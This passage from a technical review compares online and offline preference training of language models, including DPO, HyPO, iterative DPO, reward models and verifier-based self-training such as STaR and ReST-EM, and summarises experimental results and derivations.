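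On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with plain DPO, and its divergence was 49 rather than 69. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, but this gain is less certain because the three training runs varied by about 2.5 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model started at 26.0% and reached 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. So fresh answers help partly by showing how far the policy has moved, even without new judgements of their quality. HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than PPO, which also scores its samples. Song, Swamy and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain all the advantages of online training.

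The theory is also about the worst case. In practice, what a model learns about one response affects others, so training may shift probability to good responses outside the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues simulated 100 possible responses, each with 16 numerical features that determined its reward. The preference pairs included only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. DPO still made the best response more probable, while lowering the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In a second simulation, with 500 responses that had no features in common, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, however bad they were. Language models use the same parameters for all responses, but this doesn't guarantee that they will generalise towards better ones.

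This account is consistent with the shuffling experiment, even though Tang and colleagues concluded from it that coverage alone could not explain the gap. They tested whether the data contained the responses the online policy had generated. DPO's guarantee requires coverage of every policy that training could reach, including bad ones the online run never came near. The 128,000 saved pairs cover a tiny part of that space, so the shuffled run could still drift to text that no pair covered.

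Unlike the work of Song, Swamy and colleagues, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses iterative DPO, in which a judge labels each new batch. It uses a simplified model with fixed features. With a fixed dataset, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs. When each batch comes from the current policy, a better policy produces more informative pairs, which improve the policy further, so the error can fall much faster. This argument depends on the policy improving at the start, but some models learn little from their own first answers.

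### When fixed data worked better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns more from its own recent answers in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds, resetting the reference model each round. In each round they used either fixed pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many models, or pairs of new answers from the current model. Both kinds of pair had the same prompts, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled them all.

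The models differed in how much training they had already had. Meta had aligned Llama 3 with human preferences, while Zephyr and Phi-2 had only had supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

| Training data | Llama 3, 8B | Zephyr, 7B | Phi-2, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed pairs | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
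| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed pairs, then fixed pairs | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed pairs, then own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers, then fixed pairs | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own answers, then own answers | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 always gained more from its own answers than from the fixed pairs. Zephyr first needed a round of training on the fixed pairs, after which its own answers improved it four times as much as another round of fixed pairs. Using its own answers in both rounds gave Zephyr the worst result of the four two-round schedules. Phi-2 did slightly better on the fixed pairs throughout, but it hardly learned from either.

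A weak model's two answers may both be poor, and then the label only identifies the less poor one. Sun, Li and colleagues drew two answers per prompt, while the usual method draws about eight and pairs the best with the worst. More samples might have made the models' own answers more useful. Each round also lasted almost 500 updates, and the model's "own answers" came from the start of the round. The experiment compares data by who wrote it and does not test frequent renewal.

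To test whether it matters which model wrote the answers, Sun, Li and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3. GPT-4 rated these answers above the preferred answers in the fixed dataset, but the two answers in each pair were similar, as two answers from one model usually are. In the first round, training on Llama 3's pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own pairs and 12.7 for the fixed pairs. After a first round on fixed pairs, a second round added 8.6 points with Llama 3's pairs, 12.5 with Zephyr's own and 3.0 with more fixed pairs.

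Sun, Li and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied data first, to learn what people prefer, and high-quality data later. Their results suggest that which model wrote the answers matters only a little. Without the correction for length, Zephyr scored 37.0% after the second round with Llama's answers and 36.9% with its own.

They also propose a test for choosing which data to use. A judge compares the model's current answers with those in the fixed dataset on about 2,000 prompts, and the developer uses whichever source wins more often. The test takes about 3% of the computation of one pass of DPO training. Before the first round, Llama 3's answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%.

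The test identified the better source in eight of the nine cases in the table, the exception being Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. It was also correct in all six cases with two other models, although several differences were smaller than a point. It was less reliable with another preference loss, SLiC-HF. In one case it favoured Llama 3's own answers, and training on them cut the win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on on-policy data can destabilise training, and calls for more work on when such data help.

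These findings are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues because the two fixed datasets differ. Their dataset resembled the starting model's own answers, so it contained little that the model could not have produced through sampling. UltraFeedback contains answers that Zephyr would seldom have written, which matters because a model that seldom writes good answers has to get them from elsewhere.

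### Rewriting old answers in the model's own words

*Beyond Online Sampling* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method meant to combine the content of a fixed dataset with the style of the current model. In each round, the model receives a prompt and an existing response, and rewrites the response in its own words. It does this for both responses in a pair, and the rewritten pair keeps the old label. The model is then trained on the rewritten pairs with DPO, and the improved model rewrites the original dataset again. The method assumes that a response's wording determines its probability under the model, while its content determines its quality.

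Zhang and colleagues compared the rewritten pairs with fixed pairs and with new samples from the model. The table shows the first round, with percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Benchmark and model | Start | Fixed pairs | Own answers | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 41.3 | 48.7 | 50.9 | 51.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 74.4 | 73.0 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
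| AlpacaEval, Mistral 7B | 17.1 | 27.3 | 24.5 | 28.9 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B | 20.9 | 30.5 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

Training on rewritten pairs worked as well as training on the model's own answers in maths, and better for Mistral in chat. For Llama 3 in chat, it worked little better than training on the fixed pairs. Llama 3 had written Mistral's fixed chat pairs and Mistral had written Llama 3's, which probably explains the difference, since rewriting gave Mistral a stronger model's content and Llama 3 a weaker model's.

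The maths result may have another explanation. In the fixed maths pairs, the correct solution always came from the dataset and the incorrect one from the model being trained. DPO could therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise the dataset's style, without learning any mathematics. This may be why fixed pairs made Llama 3 slightly worse. Rewriting puts both solutions in the same style, so DPO can no longer use style to tell them apart. That could improve results even if closeness to the model doesn't itself help.

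Rewriting also changed the content. Llama 3 kept the final answer in 91% of the correct solutions and 87% of the incorrect ones, while Mistral kept it in only 78% and 75%. In chat, a separate reward model's preferences matched about 66% of the labels before rewriting and about 80% afterwards. Rewriting apparently made the better response easier to distinguish, which may account for some of the gain.

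By the second round, the models scored higher on GSM8K when trained on their own answers than on rewritten pairs: 81.8% against 79.8% for Llama 3, and 54.4% against 52.9% for Mistral. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment once, and GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so chance could account for differences of this size. The difference in chat was larger. In a separate experiment with a stronger reward model, Llama 3 scored 47.9% after one round on its own answers and 50.3% after two, compared with 41.0% and 45.9% for rewriting. An advantage for fresh answers would be expected if the content of the old answers becomes less relevant as the model changes, but the stronger reward model may also have helped.

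Rewriting does save sampling. The models had to write almost eight solutions per usable pair to get both a correct and an incorrect solution for half of the maths problems, while rewriting a pair takes two. This comparison leaves out the sampling of incorrect solutions for the fixed pairs.

### Closeness without freshness

None of these experiments fully separates closeness from freshness. Zhang and colleagues nearly do by keeping the old content and changing the wording, but the new wording is both fresh and close. In the shuffling experiment, a pair from the wrong stage of training is usually also less probable under the current model. A cleaner test would compare old and new responses that are equally probable under the current model and labeled by the same judge.

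GRPO experiments by Tian and colleagues suggest that a response's age alone does limited harm. Very old responses stayed useful as long as the current model could plausibly have written them. However, the researchers also changed the loss, and they tested only maths problems.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that starting with data close to the model was not enough to prevent it from forgetting other tasks as it learned a new one. Supervised fine-tuning on the initial model's own answers caused severe forgetting, although no data could have been closer to the model at the start. Sampling new answers before each pass over the data largely prevented this, and accuracy on the new task was as good as or better than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Even this infrequent renewal helped, perhaps because it kept the data close to the model as the model changed.

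Evidence from other models' answers is harder to interpret. *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on preference pairs from a 3-billion-parameter model. This improved on the starting model by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, while training on EuroLLM's own answers led to better results in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the data, not its quality. But the two sources also differed in style and ability, so the effect of who wrote the answers cannot be separated from the effects of their quality or their closeness to what EuroLLM would write.

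Developers can also make a fixed dataset more like the current model's own answers by giving more weight to responses that the model is likely to write. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a way to make offline training more reliable. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* instead trains a small separate model to estimate how far the fixed data differ from what the current model would write, and uses those estimates to coordinate new sampling with training.

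Weighting can only change how much existing responses count, so it could not supply the comparisons missing from the example of the invented citations.

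## Or does the gain come from the separate reward model?

New samples can supply missing comparisons, but a person or a model has to judge them. In the online runs of Tang and colleagues, the judge was a model trained only on the pairs that the offline policy also used, so it is unclear what the policy could learn from its labels that it could not learn from those pairs.

### No new information

The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, makes this objection precise. Let $W$ stand for what people actually prefer, $D$ for the human-labelled pairs, and $D'$ for the new pairs labelled by the reward model. The developer produces $D'$ from $D$ using random sampling and a starting model that offline training uses too. Given that starting model,

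$$I(W; D') \le I(W; D),$$

where $I$ measures how much a dataset reveals about $W$. Processing the labels can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any.

The inequality does not account for how easy the information is to use. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so writing them next to it adds no information, but it saves the reader a calculation. New samples might help a policy in the same way.

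### When both routes end at the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. They assume that training reaches the exact optimum, that the policy and the reward model can express the same reward functions, and that the policy can represent the best solution. A policy expresses a reward through its log-probabilities, as in DPO. The proof has three steps:

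1. Reward-model training and DPO minimise the same loss over the pairs, except that DPO has its implicit reward $\beta h_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score $r$.
2. Since both search the same set of functions, they find the same one, so $\beta h_{\text{DPO}}$ equals the learned reward $\hat r$ up to a constant for each prompt.
3. Online training then looks for the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. This is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(h_{\text{DPO}})$, which is the DPO policy.

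Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in three of four comparisons, the reference policy gives both equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. The reward model learns a reward gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, which makes A three times as likely as B after online training. DPO reaches the same ratio without a separate reward model.

The theorem holds no matter how few responses the data cover. But when the data cover only a few, many solutions are equally good, and the two methods may reach different ones.

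Swamy and colleagues also analyse SPIN, a self-training method that needs no judge. SPIN pairs a human-written answer, which always counts as the preferred one, with a new answer from the model. For a variant with a linear loss, they prove that the average update is exactly the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the human-written answers. The part that comes from the model's own answers cancels out:

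$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Training pushes down each answer as often as the model gives it, and because the probabilities must sum to one, these pushes cancel out on average. Sampling in this variant therefore takes computation and adds only noise. The cancellation requires answers from the current version of the model, so if the model writes its answers once per round, the cancellation is exact only for the first update. The logistic loss in DPO also breaks the cancellation because it gives some pairs more weight than others.

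### One round of new summaries

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes also agree in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the offline policy directly on about 93,000 human-labelled pairs, and trained the reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model.

For the online version, Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy and paired the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. They trained on these pairs with the same DPO loss, optimiser and settings, using the model that generated the summaries as the reference. They call this online DPO, but they generated all the summaries before training began, so it was one round of iterative DPO, lasting about 725 updates of 128 pairs each.

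With GPT-4o as the judge, training on the new pairs gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO. The gap stayed about the same with fewer human-labelled pairs. Both versions took the same number of updates, so longer training does not explain the difference. Training on a round of new summaries also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same pairs as that policy. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail in practice.

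### Explanations they reject

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels are redundant, and that one could in principle compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. But that computation is infeasible for a real language model, so sampling may still be valuable as a practical substitute.

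They tested one version of this idea. If redundant samples make the search for a good policy easier, adding more should help further. They added prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the training data, but the win rate barely rose. This is evidence against a benefit from quantity alone. It is weaker evidence on whether fresh samples help, because the additional summaries came from the same version of the model.

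Another possible explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but note that HyPO's KL penalty does not close the whole gap. Some methods without a reference policy also perform well.

They also considered whether reward models benefit more from varied data. The original summaries came from many policies, so they built a narrower dataset using only summaries from the fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of new summaries still improved the offline DPO policy.

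Finally, they found the reward model more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, even on ordinary held-out pairs. They also trained a policy to rank responses by its log-probabilities alone, without a reference model. Its accuracy on pairs fell between that of the reward model and that of DPO. The three came in the same order when choosing the best of several new summaries. The reward model's greater accuracy could explain the better policy, but it leaves open why two models with the same starting point and data should differ in accuracy.

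### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues keep the explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to select each token according to which continuation is likely to lead to a good response.

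Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even when they could represent both. A reward model may therefore learn people's preferences from a dataset too small to teach a policy directly. Online training then searches for a policy that does well under this simple reward model, whereas offline DPO must search among all policies. The theorem does not rule this out because it assumes both searches find the exact optimum over the same functions.

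Judging summaries does seem fairly easy. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as models of the policy's size, and larger ones did no better.

If this explanation is right, new samples should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks. In one, the model had to summarise a post in two words, so writing a summary was about as easy as judging one. Training the offline DPO policy on a round of new summaries raised its win rate by about one point at most. In the other, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. A judge without access to the reference would have to work out what it says, which is as hard as writing it. A round of new summaries did not improve the score, although another pass of offline DPO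 raised it slightly, which shows that improvement was still possible.

Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit the idea that a policy needs fresh data to correct its own mistakes. With two-word answers, the policy has little opportunity to produce text that the training data do not cover. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model had to predict the wording of summaries it had no access to, and fresh samples are of little use when the reward model is inaccurate. If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish with enough human labels, but the whole dataset was apparently too small to show this.

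### Why the implicit reward is less accurate

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* had already found that DPO's implicit reward was consistently less accurate than a separate reward model, in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that DPO's need to learn to write as well as to judge does not explain this difference.

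An implicit reward depends on the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before, so it can be high even for a response that remains very rare. Suppose a model gives each correct answer a probability of one in a trillion. If training triples that probability and makes no incorrect answer more likely, the implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model will still almost never write a correct answer.

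They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward model generated no correct routes, but it ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the lower accuracy to reliance on the exact wording of the training responses. DPO changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the reward of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning. A separate reward model uses the network's internal representation of the text, which captures more of the meaning. In a simple test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both ranked every pair correctly in the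 original wording. When the responses were paraphrased, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones got only about 2% right.

The difference was smaller on real preference data. On average over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, the percentages of correctly ranked pairs were:

| Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
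|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same kind of pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The implicit reward was better on mathematics and code, so a separate reward model is not always better. In iterative training, the prompts usually stay similar from round to round while the language model's wording changes, which probably favours the separate reward model.

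These results do not rule out the generation–verification gap as a reason why online training produces better policies. Razin and colleagues say the gap may contribute, but does not explain why the implicit reward is less accurate.

### When a separate reward model should help

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains more exactly why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy. A reward model only has to learn the reward of the finished response. The policy can be complicated even when the reward is simple, because its token probabilities must also reflect the rewards of all the responses that could follow from each point, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to produce them.

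They work this out for an artificial task with two-token responses, in which the reward of the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared error of a reward model can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, and that of DPO only to $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000, so DPO would need roughly three times as many pairs for the same error, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires a search for the relevant features that is impractical at scale, and a practical method has a weaker guarantee.

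But if the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences and the policy is not, DPO can reach the best policy while two-stage training cannot. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Two-stage training did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers. It did worse when they left the policy unrestricted but trained only the reward model's last block and output layer.

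### Soft labels from a separate reward model

If the gain comes from the separate reward model, that model should also help without new samples. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, a larger "golden" model labelled the original pairs and determined the final win rates. The separate reward model used in training had the same size and starting point as the policy and learned only from those labelled pairs.

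Their offline method, DP3O, keeps the original responses but softens their labels. The reward model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the labelled winner is really better, and the policy learns to match a mixture of that estimate and the original label:

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -q\log p_\theta - (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the labelled winner. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat p = 0.6$, the target for $p_\theta$ is 0.8, compared with 1 in DPO. The method is the same as DPO when $\alpha = 1$, and when $\alpha = 0$ it trains the policy in the same way as the RPO loss of Sun and colleagues with $\eta = 1$.

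The iterative runs followed the standard recipe with eight responses per prompt, using a third of the prompts in each of three rounds. The table gives the average, in percent, of the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. In the noisy runs, Zhang, Zhou and Cai flipped each original label with 30% or 45% probability.

| Training | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Hours, no flips |
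|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

When no labels were flipped, soft labels closed only about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, or about a third as measured by the increase in the golden reward, although Zhang, Zhou and Cai call the results of DP3O and iterative DPO comparable. DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO, so a developer with little computing power might still reasonably prefer it.

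Making the policy less certain does not fully explain why soft labels helped. Two methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO on the clean data. DP3O also did worse when the soft labels came from an implicit reward instead of the separate reward model.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai suggest that the implicit reward fits the training labels too closely. When they assigned the labels at random, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO memorised them almost perfectly, while a separate reward model of the same size learned almost nothing from them. They point out that the reward model's output layer has only about 2,000 parameters, while the policy's has about 103 million. Both models have the same large network below the output layer, so the reward model could probably have memorised the labels too with different training.

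### Why noisy labels can ruin iterative training

The reward model still has to learn something true from the labels. Iterative DPO remained better than offline DPO when 30% of the labels were flipped, but with 45% flipped it was far worse and declined with every round. After the third round it won 17% of comparisons with its starting model, while offline DPO won 52%.

The reward model had apparently learned to score some feature of bad answers highly, since random scores would not have pushed the policy consistently towards worse answers. Ordinary DPO makes this problem worse because it doesn't account for the size of a preference, whereas soft labels give an uncertain reward model less influence. DP3O also kept the original responses, which limited how many bad answers the reward model could reward.

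A 45% flip rate is extreme, since it makes the labels little better than random. But the result shows that iterative training does not reliably benefit from a separate reward model. When the reward model is poor, offline training on the original labels can be safer.

### How far the explanations compete

Fresh samples determine which answers the policy learns about, and the reward model determines what it learns about them. Both can matter at once. Another experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai gives an idea of how much. They repeated iterative DPO with the policy's own implicit reward as the judge, and also combined new responses with soft labels. The average win rates on clean data were:

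| Source of the labels | Original responses | Three rounds of new responses |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Separate reward model, hard labels | – | 72.7 |
| Separate reward model, soft labels | 68.0 | 74.3 |

New responses raised the win rate by 3.5 points without a separate reward model and by 6.3 points with soft labels from one. The reward model also helped more when the responses were new, adding 7.5 points instead of 4.7. This suggests that each makes the other more useful, although these are small models on one dataset and the differences may be partly due to chance.

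Results on the narrower dataset of Swamy and colleagues also suggest that a reward model alone is not enough. The original pairs in that dataset already came from the fine-tuned model. When that model wrote new summaries and the reward model labelled them, training on the result did only about as well as offline DPO. Results improved when the samples came from the offline DPO policy instead. If the reward model's simplicity fully explained the gain, we would expect it to help in the first case too.

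Two other experiments each used the same reward model offline and online, but they got opposite results. In *WildReward* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model hardly improved when it learned from responses it had written before training, but improved with online DPO. The online runs chose from eight responses per prompt and the offline runs from four, which may explain part of the difference. In *CroCo*, offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B by about 0.6 points on Danish tasks, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes the weaker online result to the policy exploiting errors in the reward model, but the differences are small and the online results varied a lot.

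A cleaner experiment would start with one set of human-labelled pairs and train four policies. Two would learn from responses the starting model wrote in advance, and two from responses the current model wrote in each round. In each pair of policies, one would get its labels from a separate reward model and the other from an implicit reward. All four would use the same prompts, the same number of candidates and hard labels. If the whole gain came from the separate reward model, that model would help just as much with the old responses. If it came from freshness, new responses would help equally whichever reward supplied the labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai come close to this design, but their original pairs had only two responses to choose from, and they did not test hard labels from the reward model on those pairs.

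### When new samples bring new judgements

The puzzle disappears when the judge has information that the original pairs lack. This information can come from people who label each round's answers, a verifier program that checks the answers, or a reward model trained on other data. Most of the earlier experiments on refresh intervals used a verifier or such a reward model, so their results do not depend on how the puzzle is resolved.

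In this situation, the choice of which answers to judge becomes important. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that no offline method can improve on DPO's slow rate of learning from a fixed dataset in the worst case if all its samples come from the starting model.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO in protein structure prediction. An external program, the oracle, scores the structures that a model proposes, and each developer can get only a limited number of scores. With 100 scores, the two methods did about equally well on the protein tested. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average similarity to the correct structure of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Offline DPO, which used all its scores on proposals from the untrained model, stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of scores.

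The advantage of online training may shrink for larger models. *Aletheia* (2026) trained language models to judge computer code, using rewards that a program could check. Online GRPO beat offline DPO by 23 points for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but by less than 7 points for those with 14 billion. The two methods also use different losses, so fresh data may account for only part of either gap.

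## How does the loop work where answers can be checked?

A verifier brings new information into every round, because a known answer or a set of tests settles whether a new solution is correct. The simplest method of this kind needs neither preference pairs nor a reward model:

1. The current model writes one or more solutions to each training problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code on tests.
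3. The developer discards the incorrect solutions and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round.

Apart from the filter, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text the model wrote. The problems need known answers, but nobody has to write worked solutions.

### From expert iteration to ReST-EM

The idea predates language models that reason in text. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017, a search procedure finds better moves than the policy would choose alone, and the policy learns to imitate them. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) note in *Beyond Human Data* that the original version used Monte Carlo tree search, while their own method samples many solutions and keeps the correct ones.

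*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to written reasoning with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Given a few worked examples, the model wrote one solution to each problem. Where it failed, it received the correct answer as a hint and tried again, and successful second attempts entered the dataset without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, STaR reached 72.5%, against 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1% to only 10.7%.

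ReST, the translation method of Gulcehre and colleagues, uses a learned reward model instead of a verifier. The reward model can give scores between 0 and 1, so the developer can fine-tune several times on one set of samples, raising the threshold each time (for instance from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9) to keep a smaller and better part of it. A verifier gives only 0 or 1, so every threshold in between keeps the same solutions and there is only one distinct filtering step.

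Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a single round of the loop. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested it on GSM8K in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. A model already fine-tuned on the human solutions generated 100 new ones per problem. The researchers kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations, added the human solutions, and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the result. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and from 43.0% to 49.1% for one with 13 billion, but it did not improve for one with 33 billion (54.6% before, 54.5% after). The largest model had little new to learn from its own solutions. On the training problems, 89 of every 100 were correct, but they contained an average of only 2.8 distinct lists of equations per problem, against about 5.3 for the smaller models. Fine-tuning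 on the pooled solutions of several models raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%.

ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, returns to a verifier and several rounds. The methods differ mainly in how many solutions they sample and where each round's training starts:

| Method | Solutions per problem | Training starts from | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint | Original model | Dozens on GSM8K |
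| ReST | Many, scored by a reward model | Latest model | 1 or 2 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Up to 100 | Original model | 1 |
| ReST-EM | 32 in maths, 64 in code | Original model | Up to 3 |

These results all date from 2022 and 2023, and their scores are far below those of current models, but the loop still works the same way.

### The expectation-maximisation derivation

Singh and colleagues derive the loop from expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the relevant data is unobserved. Here the unobserved part is the worked solution. With a reward $r(x,y)$ of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the policy's success rate on a problem $x$ is

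$$s_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Training should raise $\log s_\theta(x)$, but the sum runs over all possible responses. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound that is easier to handle. For any distribution $q$ over correct responses,

$$\log s_\theta(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log r(x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

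EM raises this bound in two alternating steps. The E-step keeps the current parameters $\theta_t$ and chooses the best $q$:

$$q_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{s_{\theta_t}(x)}.$$

The distribution $q_t$ is the current policy restricted to correct responses, and a developer can draw from it by sampling solutions from the policy and discarding the wrong ones. The M-step holds $q_t$ fixed and adjusts the parameters $\theta$. Only the KL term depends on $\theta$, so the M-step maximises $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_t}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions.

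After the E-step, the bound equals $\log s_{\theta_t}(x)$, so an M-step that raises the bound's average over the problems raises the average of $\log s_\theta(x)$ by at least as much. This guarantee assumes unlimited samples and applies only to the training problems.

### Only the first update is on-policy

In practice, Singh and colleagues leave out the division by the success rate and maximise

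$$J_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_t}}\big[r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose fine-tuning starts from the model that wrote the solutions. Since $\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \nabla\pi_\theta$, the first gradient is

$$\nabla J_t(\theta)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_t} = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_t} = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta_t}.$$

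The right-hand side is the gradient of the expected reward, which on-policy policy-gradient methods follow. So at the first update, fine-tuning on filtered samples moves the model in the same direction as online reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning and the policy gradient begin to differ at the second update, because the policy gradient requires samples from $\pi_\theta$ while the dataset still comes from $\pi_{\theta_t}$. Fine-tuning does not apply the importance weights $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\theta_t}$ that would correct for this.

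ReST-EM departs from the policy gradient even earlier, because it restarts training from the original model in every round. The original model generates the solutions only in the first round, so in later rounds the data is off-policy from the first update, although it comes from the best policy so far. STaR also restarts from the original model, so Zelikman and colleagues call it an approximation to a policy gradient.

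Dividing by the success rate affects which problems count most. Without it, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 29 of its 32 samples, and one it solves 5% of the time contributes 1.6 on average. Singh and colleagues narrow this gap by keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

### Why a second round can be useless on one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by one route 6% of the time and by another 2% of the time, and is wrong the remaining 92%. Filtering removes the wrong answers. If fine-tuning fits the remaining distribution exactly, the new model uses the two routes 75% and 25% of the time and is never wrong. In a second round, the verifier has nothing to remove, so $q$ equals the current policy and the M-step changes nothing.

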